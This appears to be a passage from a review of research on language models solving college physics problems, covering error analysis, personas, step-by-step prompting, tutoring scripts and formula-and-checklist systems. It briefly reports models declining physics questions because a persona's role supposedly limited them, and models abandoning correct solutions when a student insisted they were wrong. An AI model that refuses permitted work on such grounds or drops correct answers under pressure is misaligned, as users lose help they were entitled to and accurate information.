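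But the help always came from the solution to the problem the model was trying to solve. A formula sheet would contain Gauss's law but not the field at the plate for this particular charged material. A worked example about another pair of plates might show the method but leave the model to derive all the new results. Neither is equivalent to a correct intermediate result, so the CFE-Bench gains don't carry over to them.

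This limit is less serious for feedback on homework. An instructor who sets a quiz problem normally has its solution, and a tutoring system can refer to the intermediate results when it checks a student's work. A student who brings a new problem to a chatbot has no solution to give it.

Symbolic solvers and verified calculators, which Gao and colleagues suggest, could supply some of the missing results by differentiating or combining terms. They would not help if the model had already written the wrong equation.

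### Where the first error falls

*PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined how often the wrong equation comes first on much harder material. Its 11,586 Olympiad-level problems with diagrams come from the training material of prize-winning secondary-school students in China. Of the models, Grok 4.2 scored highest at 33.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 28.1%. Trained students reached 48.5%, although this counts only the best of two or three students' attempts at each problem.

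Three language models divided each response into its main steps and marked every step as correct, partly correct or wrong. The first step that was not fully correct was, on average, step 2.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.57 for GPT-4o and about 1.4 for weaker open models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went wrong at the first step in 97% of cases. At most 7.8% of any model's failures involved only the last step.

These positions can't be compared directly with the units in CFE-Bench, because the judges divided up the model's own solution, probably into larger steps. First errors also tend to come early partly by chance, since an error in a late step can be the first only if every earlier step is right. With 11 steps and 90% accuracy at each, about 15% of failed solutions would first go wrong at the first step and only 5% at the last.

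The kinds of mistake give stronger evidence that the trouble starts early. Xu and colleagues classified 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers:

| Main error | Share |
|---|---|
| Misread the physical situation | 31% |
| Chose or applied a physical law wrongly | 25% |
| Made an algebraic or symbolic mistake | 18% |
| Stopped before the solution was complete | 13% |
| Misread the geometry or diagram | 8% |
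| Made a numerical mistake | 6% |

About two thirds of these errors are in how the model set up the problem. In one, Claude was asked whether a country between 20° and 50° north can launch an unpowered satellite that always stays above that range of latitudes. Claude wrongly said yes, and careful calculation afterwards could not have fixed the mistake. The plane of any such orbit passes through the centre of the Earth, so the satellite must either stay above the equator or cross it twice on every orbit.

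Claude Opus 4.6 ran without extended reasoning in this test, and the problems are harder than ordinary coursework, so the shares may differ for a reasoning model on a college assignment. On a sample of 800 responses, the judges' step scores were close to those of human experts, though less close in optics and modern physics.

Xu and colleagues also gave models help taken from the solutions. A written hint changed the answer scores of six models by between −0.5 and +0.3 percentage points, while diagrams of the intermediate stages raised scores by 0.3 to 2.7 points. The small effect of the written hints agrees with the CFE-Bench finding about sub-questions if the hints pointed towards a method without giving a result.

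Access to Python made a larger difference. On a set of 400 problems, it raised Claude's score by 15 points and GPT-4o's by 3.5. The set contained extra numerical problems and equations, which favours a calculation tool. Claude's gain is still plausible, because algebraic and numerical mistakes made up about a quarter of its failures, and removing all of them would have raised its overall score by roughly 17 points.

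### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The same multiplication applies to separate problems. If errors on different problems are independent, a model that solves 92% of undergraduate physics problems would answer every problem correctly in a ten-problem homework set only about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43).

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured this kind of consistency in 18 models, using questions that most people find easy. Its 544 prompts require skills such as counting objects in a picture, simple arithmetic and following instructions. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variations.

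The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt, and they succeeded on every prompt family when one success in four attempts was enough. But when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variations, their average fell to 85.8%. The highest score was 92.4%, from a model that *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies as GPT-6.2 Astra. For comparison, four independent attempts at 97% accuracy would all succeed 89% of the time.

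These numbers overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it during preparation. The questions are also not college STEM. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols, as in the physics questions where models misread a drawing.

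The failures on this exam were mostly occasional slips, since the top models always succeeded within four attempts. But on the corrected UGPhysics questions, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's remaining errors were on questions it failed every time.

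## What personas and generic prompts change

In the CFE-Bench experiments, a verified intermediate result could lead the model to a correct solution because it supplied information the model had failed to work out. A persona prompt contains no subject matter, so it cannot supply that information.

A persona can change a model's style, vocabulary and level of detail, and sometimes the content of its answer. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a way to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. The plain request produced a generic plan for a prediction program. When the user added "as a data scientist", the model addressed the shortage of sepsis cases in the data and warned that heavy fluids, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be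 dangerous after a brain injury. The persona contained none of this information, which the model had learned in training but did not use in answering the plain request.

A persona might lead a model to mention a condition on a physical law it would otherwise leave out, but the persona can't supply a condition the model never learned or reveal a lost minus sign.

### Personas on factual questions

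*Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (Kang, Yu and Kim, 2025) tested 18 personas on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3, using 144 biology, 100 chemistry and 102 physics questions at college level from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Five personas were occupations, and the rest were personality types, such as "scientific person" or "social person". Each score is an average of nine runs, three for each of three wordings. The table shows the results for the two GPT models with the four scientific occupations.

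| Persona | GPT-3.5: biology | GPT-3.5: chemistry | GPT-3.5: physics | GPT-4o mini: biology | GPT-4o mini: chemistry | GPT-4o mini: physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 47.7% | 54.3% | 95.1% | 63.3% | 89.9% |
| Scientist | 74.2% | 51.6% | 52.2% | 94.0% | 61.6% | 87.0% |
| Biologist | 74.3% | 47.0% | 40.2% | 94.4% | 64.2% | 88.8% |
| Chemist | 72.1% | 49.9% | 42.5% | 93.4% | 63.2% | 89.5% |
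| Physicist | 71.8% | 51.4% | 50.5% | 94.0% | 62.8% | 88.5% |

In physics, neither GPT model scored higher with any of the 18 personas than with no persona. For GPT-3.5, "scientist" came closest, with about two fewer correct answers out of 102.

Some personas did help in other subjects. GPT-3.5 gained 3.9 points in chemistry with the scientist persona, and the smaller Llama gained 3.1 points in biology with the biologist persona. The smaller Llama also gained 1.9 points in physics with the scientist persona, but its scores varied by about three points between runs. Expertise probably doesn't explain any of these gains. GPT-3.5 did better at chemistry as a physicist than as a chemist, and GPT-4o mini got its best chemistry score as a "social person", with about one more right answer than with no persona.

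The largest effects of personas were drops in score. A biologist persona lowered GPT-3.5's physics score by 14 points, and in 22% of its responses the model declined to answer, citing the limits of its role. This was partly due to the prompts, one of which told the model to mirror the persona's knowledge and abilities. GPT-4o mini almost never refused in this way. With no persona, it also scored 36 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same physics questions, a far larger gain than any persona produced.

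Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, trying 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". The current version of the paper covers nine open models from four families. Some prompts gave the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others gave it to the listener ("You are talking to a lawyer"), and each kind had a variant that began with "Imagine". A model given every combination would receive about 1.6 million prompts.

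No role significantly improved accuracy over asking the question without one. Most had no significant effect, and a few lowered accuracy. Roles that matched the question's subject did slightly better than roles that did not.

When Zheng and colleagues picked the best of 162 roles for each question after seeing the answers, accuracy rose a lot. This is weak evidence that roles help, because a model that guessed at random among four options would also get almost every question right at least once in 162 tries. Their methods for picking the best role in advance often did no better than choosing one at random.

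Some studies have found that personas can help. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (Kong and colleagues, 2024) reported that roles improved models' reasoning, possibly because a role can prompt a model to work step by step. If so, models that already do this have less to gain. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert personas often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm, but that irrelevant details in a persona, such as a name or a colour, frequently lowered performance even in the largest models. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. Results varied more between personas than between paraphrases, so a persona has some effect beyond rewording the prompt, but nobody can reliably predict whether it will raise or lower accuracy.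 The Wharton School's fourth *Prompting Science* report (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found, in the words of its title, that "Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy".

### Reasoning models and longer answers

There is less evidence for reasoning models. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six small open models, two of them trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output. For each subject, they compared results with the matching expert persona to the average across all 12 of their personas.

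| Reasoning model and test | No persona | Matching expert | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, MMLU | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MMLU | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B, open-ended STEM questions (marks out of 10) | 5.8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B, open-ended STEM questions (marks out of 10) | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

On the open-ended questions, which another language model graded, the matching expert persona did no better than the average persona. Hu and colleagues conclude that the extra text in the prompt, not the expertise, helped these models.

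The drops on MMLU are harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model in the same study, fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science questions with an expert persona. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of its responses probably broke the required format. Format errors may also explain some of R1-Qwen-7B's 18-point loss.

In other cases, the reasoning itself was worse. One problem was to find the probability that two dice total at least 3. Only one of the 36 outcomes, a pair of ones, totals less than 3, so the probability is 35/36. Mistral 7B gave this answer with no persona, but when given the persona of a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3. The persona did not prevent an elementary mistake, though a single example could be due to chance.

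Ji and colleagues tested newer and larger models on open-ended work. They took real conversations in which a user had given a chatbot a role and a task, and made two versions of each request that differed only in the role. The requests included rules, such as "respond in exactly 8 sentences", and a simulated user continued each conversation for a few turns. A program checked whether the responses followed the rules, and a language model judged the rest with the same checklist for both versions. The table shows the change in score with a persona, in percentage points, for five of the eight models.

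| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable procedure | Obeying explicit rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |

Most models gave more expert detail and more complete procedures, and these gains remained after the researchers controlled for the answers' greater length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception. Every model broke more of the explicit rules, especially those about content rather than layout.

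Ji and colleagues' results don't establish whether personas made the answers more correct, because the sign of the effect on factual accuracy changed when they used a different model as the judge. They also counted specific claims that nothing in the prompt supported. Qwen3.5-397B made such claims in 7.3% of its responses with a persona, most often statistics or the names of people and institutions. Personas increased these claims mainly by making the answers longer. A student could easily mistake the added detail for a sign that the answer is reliable.

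None of these studies tested a persona on a frontier reasoning model solving multi-step physics problems. A persona could not raise scores much on introductory problems, since o4-mini solved 96% of the text-only problems in Bralin and Rebello's test without one.

### "Think step by step"

An instruction to reason step by step has a clearer mechanism than a persona does, because once the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use it in later steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the method with worked examples in the prompt. Researchers soon found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" often worked without examples, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, notes that it often helps less than a prompt written by hand for the task.

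The survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) reports that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on multi-step arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%, and that GPT-4 benefited less.

In *Examining the Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Science and Engineering Problem-Solving*, Wang, Burkholder and colleagues (2023) tried the instruction with ChatGPT, running GPT-4, on 40 homework problems from a college engineering-physics course. Sixteen were fully specified, with all the necessary data included, and ChatGPT solved ten of them (62.5%). The other 24 were under-specified, leaving some data for the solver to find or estimate, and ChatGPT solved two (8.3%).

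It was good at naming the relevant physics concepts, and most of its failures came later. Of the 28 failed problems, 14 went wrong because ChatGPT misunderstood the physical arrangement, eight because it made a poor assumption about missing data, and six because of a calculation error. In one problem, a duck floats with 20% of its body below the surface of salt water, and the task is to find how thick a layer of oil would drown it. The duck's density must be about a fifth of the water's, or 0.2 × 1,025 = 205 kg/m³. ChatGPT assumed 950 kg/m³, although the problem contained what it needed for a much better estimate. (Wang and colleagues give the density as about 260 kg/m³, which appears to be a slip of their own.)

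They then added "step-by-step" to the prompt "solve the following physics problem". ChatGPT solved three of the 28 problems it had failed and failed one of the 12 it had solved, so its total rose from 12 to 14. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.81). If the new wording had no effect and each of the four changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, at least three would be gains about 31% of the time. They also ran each prompt only once per problem, so some answers might have changed even with the same wording.

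In one of the three repaired solutions, ChatGPT had first treated a marble rolling up a ramp as a sliding block. A rolling solid sphere has both translational and rotational kinetic energy, totaling ½mv² + ⅕mv² = 0.7mv², so it climbs to a height of 0.7v²/g rather than 0.5v²/g. With the new prompt, ChatGPT included the rotation.

Another problem asks how quickly a car can stop from 10 mph (4.47 m/s) without losing a coffee cup left on its roof. Friction can slow the cup by at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction, so the shortest safe time is

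t = v/(μg).

ChatGPT first assumed a deceleration of g, which amounts to setting μ = 1 and gives 0.46 seconds. With the step-by-step prompt, it wrote out the formula and noted that μ was missing. The researchers told it to make a reasonable assumption, and it chose 0.6, which gives 0.76 seconds. That instruction may have helped as much as the step-by-step prompt, though the researchers used it in both rounds whenever ChatGPT asked for missing data.

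The new prompt repaired none of the calculation errors, and the one newly failed problem went wrong in its trigonometry.

The gain was probably small because ChatGPT already wrote out its working when given the plain prompt. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters by comparing step-by-step answers with two kinds of direct answer. For one, they asked the model for only the final answer. For the other, they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

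Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model running with its reasoning mode off, gained 16.0 points on competition mathematics when the researchers compared its step-by-step answers with the forced ones. Compared with the answers it gave when merely asked to be brief, it gained only 2.7 points, because 79% of those "brief" answers ran past 16 tokens, usually with working. If long answers do about as well as step-by-step ones, the instruction can help only with the rest:

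gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers,

where w is the share of requested answers that are long. For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

When the prompt didn't mention showing working, the 29 open models in the main experiment gave long answers to almost every question in a set of school mathematics problems. In that case, the formula predicts almost no gain from adding "think step by step". The formula is only approximate, since some long answers just restate the question, but its prediction should roughly apply to a student who pastes in a homework problem without further instructions.

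The instruction to "think step-by-step" is even more redundant for reasoning models. Ma and Hewitt (2026) added it to competition mathematics problems in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, plus "think step-by-step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 71.6% | 85.8% | 84.8% |
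| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | not tested | 90.4% | 91.6% |

Reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by 55 points, but also instructing the model to reason didn't raise it further. Ma and Hewitt say that the instruction doesn't help with mathematics, but GPT-5.2's small gain and Olmo's small loss were both statistically significant. On trivia and general-knowledge questions, the instruction raised scores by 0.8 points on average. Ma and Hewitt suggest that developers have trained these models to reason about mathematics and code but not to search their own memory.

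### Roles in tutoring

A tutor who gives the full solution immediately may be correct and still teach badly. In this case, an instructor wants to change how the tutor behaves, and a prompt can do that.

Tufino and Gregorcic (2025), in *Creating a customisable freely-accessible Socratic AI physics tutor*, wrote a detailed script for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a collaborative physics tutor and respond with questions and hints instead of solutions. They also uploaded a file with a course's rules for labelling forces.

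In one dialogue, a student uploads a drawing of the forces on a falling stunt performer, with the weight labelled only "W". The tutor confirms that the two forces are right, then asks the student to relabel them according to the course's rules, which require each label to name the object that exerts the force and the object it acts on. In the other dialogue, a student has to find the current in a wire loop that moves into a magnetic field. The tutor asks which law applies, helps the student derive the voltage, and points out a misplaced decimal point. When the student struggles with the right-hand rule, the tutor splits it into smaller questions and lets the student work out the direction of the current. Standard Gemini gave the complete solution to the same problem.

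The tutor's behaviour clearly changed, but this is not yet evidence of better learning, because Tufino and Gregorcic wrote the student's side of each dialogue themselves. They did repeat each dialogue to check that the tutor behaved consistently. It is also unclear how much of the change came from the persona, since the script explicitly told the tutor to ask questions and withhold solutions. Those instructions might have worked just as well without the persona.

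Lieb and Goel tested several prompts for NewtBot, a physics chatbot built on GPT-3.5, with 50 German secondary-school students. Some versions had prompts based on teaching methods or on the context of the task, and another worked like an ordinary general-purpose model. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (Jangra and Muresan, 2025) reports that the results showed no significant difference between the prompts, probably because the groups were small. Because groups of that size could reveal only a large difference, the trial neither supports nor rules out a modest benefit.

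Jangra and Muresan's own study supports the use of hints more directly. A language model gave 41 adults a series of hints on short science questions, and the participants answered about 22% more questions than without hints. However, they rated only about 27% of the hints as informative, and the questions required a fact rather than a long derivation.

Evidence from schools is mostly descriptive. *A Systematic Review on Prompt Engineering in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that seven of 30 studies of school STEM teaching used role prompts. In one study, the words "Suppose you are a middle school math teacher" led the model to add guidance and encouragement.

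The drop in rule-following that Ji and colleagues measured could be a problem for such tutors, which have to obey rules such as "do not reveal the answer". Their tests used simpler rules about format and wording, so the drop may be larger or smaller in a physics dialogue. An instructor can check by running the same script with and without the persona and counting how often the model reveals the answer.

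Personas and generic instructions mainly change how current models behave, and neither reliably improves accuracy. An instructor who wants a model to ask questions should write that instruction out in full, whatever role the prompt assigns. The Purdue paper reports that expert annotations outperform personas, but that would prove little because personas are easy to beat on accuracy.

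## Giving the model formulas and checklists

Formulas give the model subject knowledge, which a persona does not, and checklists list what it should look for when it reviews its work. Pang and colleagues built Physics Reasoner, which uses both. The Purdue researchers cite the system as evidence that general-purpose models are unreliable, so its results are relevant both to whether models make errors and to whether expert knowledge corrects them. Tests of these aids measure how well models solve problems, not how well they give feedback.

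### How Physics Reasoner works

The system takes a model through six steps:

1. The model writes the known quantities in the problem as lines of Python, with a comment giving the meaning and unit of each.
2. It reviews and corrects those lines with a checklist.
3. It decides which subfields of physics the problem belongs to, picks relevant formulas from a stored set, and adds them to the program as comments.
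4. It completes the program.
5. It reviews and corrects the program with another checklist.
6. The computer runs the program, and the number it prints is the answer.

The variable checklist, used in step 2, is for checking that the model has extracted every known quantity, named each one clearly, converted it to standard units and kept vectors apart from scalars. The code checklist, used in step 5, is for checking that the program solves the right problem with suitable formulas, defines its constants correctly, and prints the requested quantity in the requested unit. Pang and colleagues wrote the checklists after studying models' mistakes, and kept them short because long instructions distracted the models. They also wrote versions for particular fields, since models working on electricity problems often confused Coulomb's constant k with ε₀.

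The formulas come from the three physics textbooks that supply the problems in SciBench, the benchmark used to test the system. This gives the formulas a good chance of being relevant. Pang and colleagues collected 1,124 formulas, then removed duplicates, intermediate lines of calculation and results that held only for one worked example. That left 122 formulas in 36 subfields. The published example of an entry is Kepler's third law, which relates the time an orbit takes to its size:

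| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Kepler's Third Law |
| Formula | `T ** 2 = (4 * pi ** 2 / G * M) * a ** 3` |
| Variables | T is the period of the orbit, G the gravitational constant, M the mass of the central body and a the semi-major axis (half the longest width of the orbit) |

The printed formula needs brackets around `G * M`. Without them, Python would divide by G and then multiply by M, when it should divide by both. With the Sun's mass of 2 × 10³⁰ kg, it would calculate the Earth's orbital period as 2 × 10³⁰ years instead of one. The mistake may exist only in the paper, and a model that knows Kepler's law might correct it, but a small mistake like this in curated material could cause wrong answers on every problem that uses the formula.

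Pang and colleagues wanted each entry to explain when its formula applies. The Kepler entry has no such explanation, although the law in this form requires the orbiting body to be much lighter than the central one. Their collision formulas do include conditions:

| Formula | Condition |
|---|---|
| v₁′ = (m₁ − m₂)v₁/(m₁ + m₂) + 2m₂v₂/(m₁ + m₂) | One-dimensional elastic collision |
| v = (m₁v₁ + m₂v₂)/(m₁ + m₂) | One-dimensional completely inelastic collision |

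Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two particles, v₁ and v₂ their velocities before the collision, v₁′ the first particle's velocity afterwards, and v the velocity they share if they stick together. The formulas come from the collision problem in which the model first chose an elastic formula for an inelastic collision. The labels did not prevent the mistake, but the review with the code checklist caught it.

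### The charged cylinder

GPT-3.5's mistake on the charged cylinder problem shows what formulas and checklists could each contribute. The model multiplied the field by ε₀ but left out the area, and its answer, 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹, was about six times too large.

Pang and colleagues do not show their system's solution to this problem. A correct program would look something like this:

```python
import math
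length = 0.42          # m
diameter = 0.12        # m
field = 2.3            # N/C
epsilon_0 = 8.85e-12   # C^2/(N m^2)
# Gauss's law: charge = epsilon_0 * field * area
area = math.pi * diameter * length   # curved surface, m^2
charge = epsilon_0 * field * area
print(charge)          # about 3.2e-12 C
```

GPT-3.5's original solution included only the field and ε₀. The variable checklist is used to check that the model has extracted all the known quantities, so it should have drawn attention to the missing length and diameter. Once these are in the program, a solver is more likely to notice that the calculation does not use them.

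The stored formula could supply the link between charge, field and area, but the set has seven entries for Gauss's law, and how much the formula helps depends on which one the model retrieves. One common form relates the charge to the electric flux, and the model would still have to calculate the flux as the field times the area of the curved surface. Another form, for the surface of a conductor, is E = σ/ε₀, where σ is the charge per unit area. Rearranged, it gives σ = ε₀E, which is what GPT-3.5 calculated. A model that retrieved this form could repeat the mistake unless it also applied the definition of σ.

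The code checklist gives the model another chance to catch the mistake, because it includes a question about the unit of the answer. But an ordinary Python number has no unit, so the program would run without an error, and the model has to work out the unit itself.

### Scores on SciBench

Pang and colleagues compared Physics Reasoner with five other methods on 187 SciBench problems. Every method received three or four solved examples. The table shows the average accuracy across the three textbooks.

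| Model | Program-of-thought | Best of the five other methods | Physics Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.3% | 21.5% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 31.5% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 47.1% | 47.1% | 53.0% |

With GPT-3.5, Physics Reasoner solved 14 more of the 187 problems than the next-best method. It solved six more with Llama 3 and 11 more with GPT-4-turbo. Each method had only one run, and a difference of six problems could easily be due to chance. Llama 3 solved three fewer thermodynamics problems with Physics Reasoner than with plain program-of-thought. The formula set was least useful in that subject because only about half of the problems needed any of its formulas.

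Changing the model made a larger difference than adding formulas and checklists. GPT-4-turbo with plain program-of-thought scored 18 points higher than GPT-3.5 with both aids.

### Which part of the system helped

Pang and colleagues tested what each component contributed by removing them one at a time. They used GPT-3.5 on 73 problems from *Fundamentals of Physics*.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Problems solved |
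|---|---|---|
| No formulas or checklists | 28.8% | 21 |
| Formulas | 30.1% | 22 |
| Formulas and the variable checklist | 35.2% | 25 or 26 |
| Formulas and both checklists | 38.4% | 28 |

(No whole number of problems out of 73 comes to 35.2%, so that score contains a small error.)

Formulas alone raised the number of problems GPT-3.5 solved by one, while the checklists raised it by six. The result for formulas is hard to reconcile with Pang and colleagues' view that missing knowledge is one of the two main causes of failure. By their count, 58 of the 73 problems needed at least one formula from the set. GPT-3.5 failed 52 problems without any aids, so at least 37 of its failures were on problems that needed one of these formulas. If it had failed mainly because it did not know them, supplying them should have fixed far more than one failure.

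The diagnosis could still be right if the solved examples in the prompt already supplied some of the missing formulas, or if the model picked the wrong formulas from the set. Formulas may also help more when a checklist prompts the model to use them properly. Pang and colleagues never ran the checklists without the formulas, so the six extra problems could depend on both.

Another test combined the formulas with each of two more general ways of asking the model to review its work. The formulas raised accuracy from 30.1% to 31.5% with one and from 30.1% to 32.9% with the other, a gain of one or two problems, which agrees with the main result. GPT-3.5 had probably already learned many of the formulas and had more trouble using them than recalling them.

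Both checklist prompts also give the model the persona of "an excellent physics teacher". The prompts for the other steps give it the persona of an excellent physics student, and the plain program-of-thought prompt gives it none. The gains from the checklists could therefore come from the checklist questions, the teacher persona, or a second look at the work. Personas rarely improve accuracy on physics questions, so the checklist questions and the second look are more plausible explanations, but this experiment cannot separate them.

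### When a model corrects itself

Asking a model to review its answer can make the answer worse. Pang and colleagues tested two generic kinds of review, without a physics checklist. In self-correction, the model lists the problems with its answer and then rewrites it. In self-refine, it goes through its program block by block, explains the error and writes a new version. The table shows how often a review corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong when GPT-4-turbo solved the 73 problems.

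| Method | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Self-refine | 8.7% | 26.0% |
| Physics Reasoner's checklists | 16.7% | 3.9% |

Physics Reasoner solved 51 of these problems with GPT-4-turbo. This total and the rates in the table imply that it had about 49 right before the review, then corrected about four wrong answers and changed about two right answers to wrong ones. The net gain of two problems is useful, but the review left five out of six wrong answers uncorrected.

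The figures for self-correction cannot all be right. GPT-4-turbo solved 46 of the problems with plain program-of-thought and only 18 after self-correction. If self-correction fixed no wrong answers, it must have made 28 of the 46 right answers wrong, or 61%, which is about ten times the rate in the table. Whichever figure is wrong, self-correction did not help GPT-4-turbo.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. The self-refine prompt states that the model's program contains an error and includes a question about what the error is, while the self-correction prompt contains an instruction to find problems with the answer. Both encourage the model to change correct work, much as several newer models rejected correct truss solutions when a student insisted they were wrong. Physics Reasoner's checklists use neutral questions about whether each part is right. Instructors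 who write checklists should probably keep this neutral wording and make clear that the solution may need no changes.

### An independent test

Liu, Yin and colleagues (*RefTool*, 2025) ran Physics Reasoner on other models. They used the physics questions in TheoremQA, a university-level benchmark, and gave the models no solved examples. They also tested their own system, RefTool, and plain retrieval, which adds the most similar passage from the textbook *University Physics* to the prompt.

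| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program-of-thought | 48.2% | 57.9% | 45.6% | 57.0% | 52.2% |
| Physics Reasoner | 48.2% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 33.3% | 43.6% |
| Program-of-thought with textbook passages | 44.7% | 57.0% | 44.7% | 57.9% | 51.1% |
| Program-of-thought with RefTool | 53.5% | 58.8% | 49.1% | 57.9% | 54.8% |

With three of the four models, Physics Reasoner did worse than a plain request for a program (program-of-thought), and with the fourth it did no better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its complicated format requirements. Their results on 71 problems from *Fundamentals of Physics* support that explanation. Without solved examples, GPT-4o scored 36.6% with Physics Reasoner and 73.2% with program-of-thought. Adding four solved examples raised its Physics Reasoner score to 71.8%. The formula set contained the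 same physics both times, so the gain probably came mostly from showing the model how to follow the procedure.

The comparison without examples is therefore unfair to Physics Reasoner, which Pang and colleagues designed to run with them. With four examples, it averaged 67.6% across the four models, against 63.7% for program-of-thought without any. The examples alone might account for this gap, so it cannot show whether the formulas and checklists helped.

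RefTool turns textbook material into small Python functions. For the physics tests, GPT-4o used the sections of *University Physics* to write 515 functions, each with a description and an example problem. The system kept a function only if it ran and gave the right answer to its example. To solve a new problem, the model chooses a chapter, then at most one function from it.

In one example, charges of 50 μC and −25 μC are 1.0 m apart, and the task is to find the force on a 20 μC charge midway between them. The positive charge repels the middle one with

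(9.0 × 10⁹ × 50 × 10⁻⁶ × 20 × 10⁻⁶)/0.5² = 36 N.

The negative charge is half as large and attracts the middle one with 18 N. Both forces point towards the negative charge, so the total is 54 N. Gemini 1.5 Pro subtracted one force from the other and got 18 N. When given a function for Coulomb's law, it got the right total. According to its description, the function calculates the force between two charges, so the model still had to combine the forces correctly. One example is not enough to show that the function caused the improvement.

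RefTool raised the average by 2.6 percentage points, while plain retrieval lowered it by about one point. In chemistry, plain retrieval raised the average from 55.0% to 55.6%, and RefTool raised it to 57.7%. The small reasoning model o1-mini also improved with RefTool, from 56.1% to 57.9% in physics and from 60.5% to 65.6% in chemistry.

Finding the right formula is part of the difficulty. When a human expert and a model each picked a chapter for the same physics question, they chose the same one 75% to 80% of the time. When they picked functions from the same chapter, their choices overlapped only 44% to 69% of the time. Physics questions often do not name the law they require, so a solver must partly understand the solution before looking up the formula.

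### Small models

Formulas have a clearer benefit for very small models. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, July 2026) tested four models with between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The models answered three easier sets of physics questions, from introductory to undergraduate level, and two harder sets, PhysicsQA and the physics part of JEEBench, whose questions require several concepts.

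The retrieval method took the three most relevant extracts from a formula sheet for India's medical entrance exam and added them to the prompt. The sheet contains formulas and constants but no solved problems. Both the retrieval prompt and the plain chain-of-thought prompt include an "expert physics assistant" persona and an instruction to reason step by step, so the persona cannot explain the difference in their results.

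The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 2,494 solved problems. In another version, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour correct solutions over flawed ones. The table shows averages over the four models, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Easier tests | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 51.7% | 31.1% |
| Retrieved formulas | 58.7% | 37.0% |
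| Fine-tuning on solved problems | 51.0% | 32.0% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 51.3% | 32.0% |
| The researchers' step-level method | 65.9% | 50.0% |

Formulas raised 19 of the 20 scores. The average gain across the five tests was 8.6 points for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B, and 3.8 points for the strongest, Phi 3.5 Mini. This would be expected if larger models had already learned more of the formulas, but four models are too few to establish the pattern.

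The step-level method trains a model to correct its first mistake. The model solves a problem, and GPT-4o compares the solution with the reference to find the first wrong step. The reward is

r = e/(n + 1),

where e is the number of that step and n is the total number of steps. In a five-step solution, a first mistake at step 2 earns 2/6 = 0.33 and one at step 5 earns 5/6 = 0.83. A solution with no mistakes earns 1.

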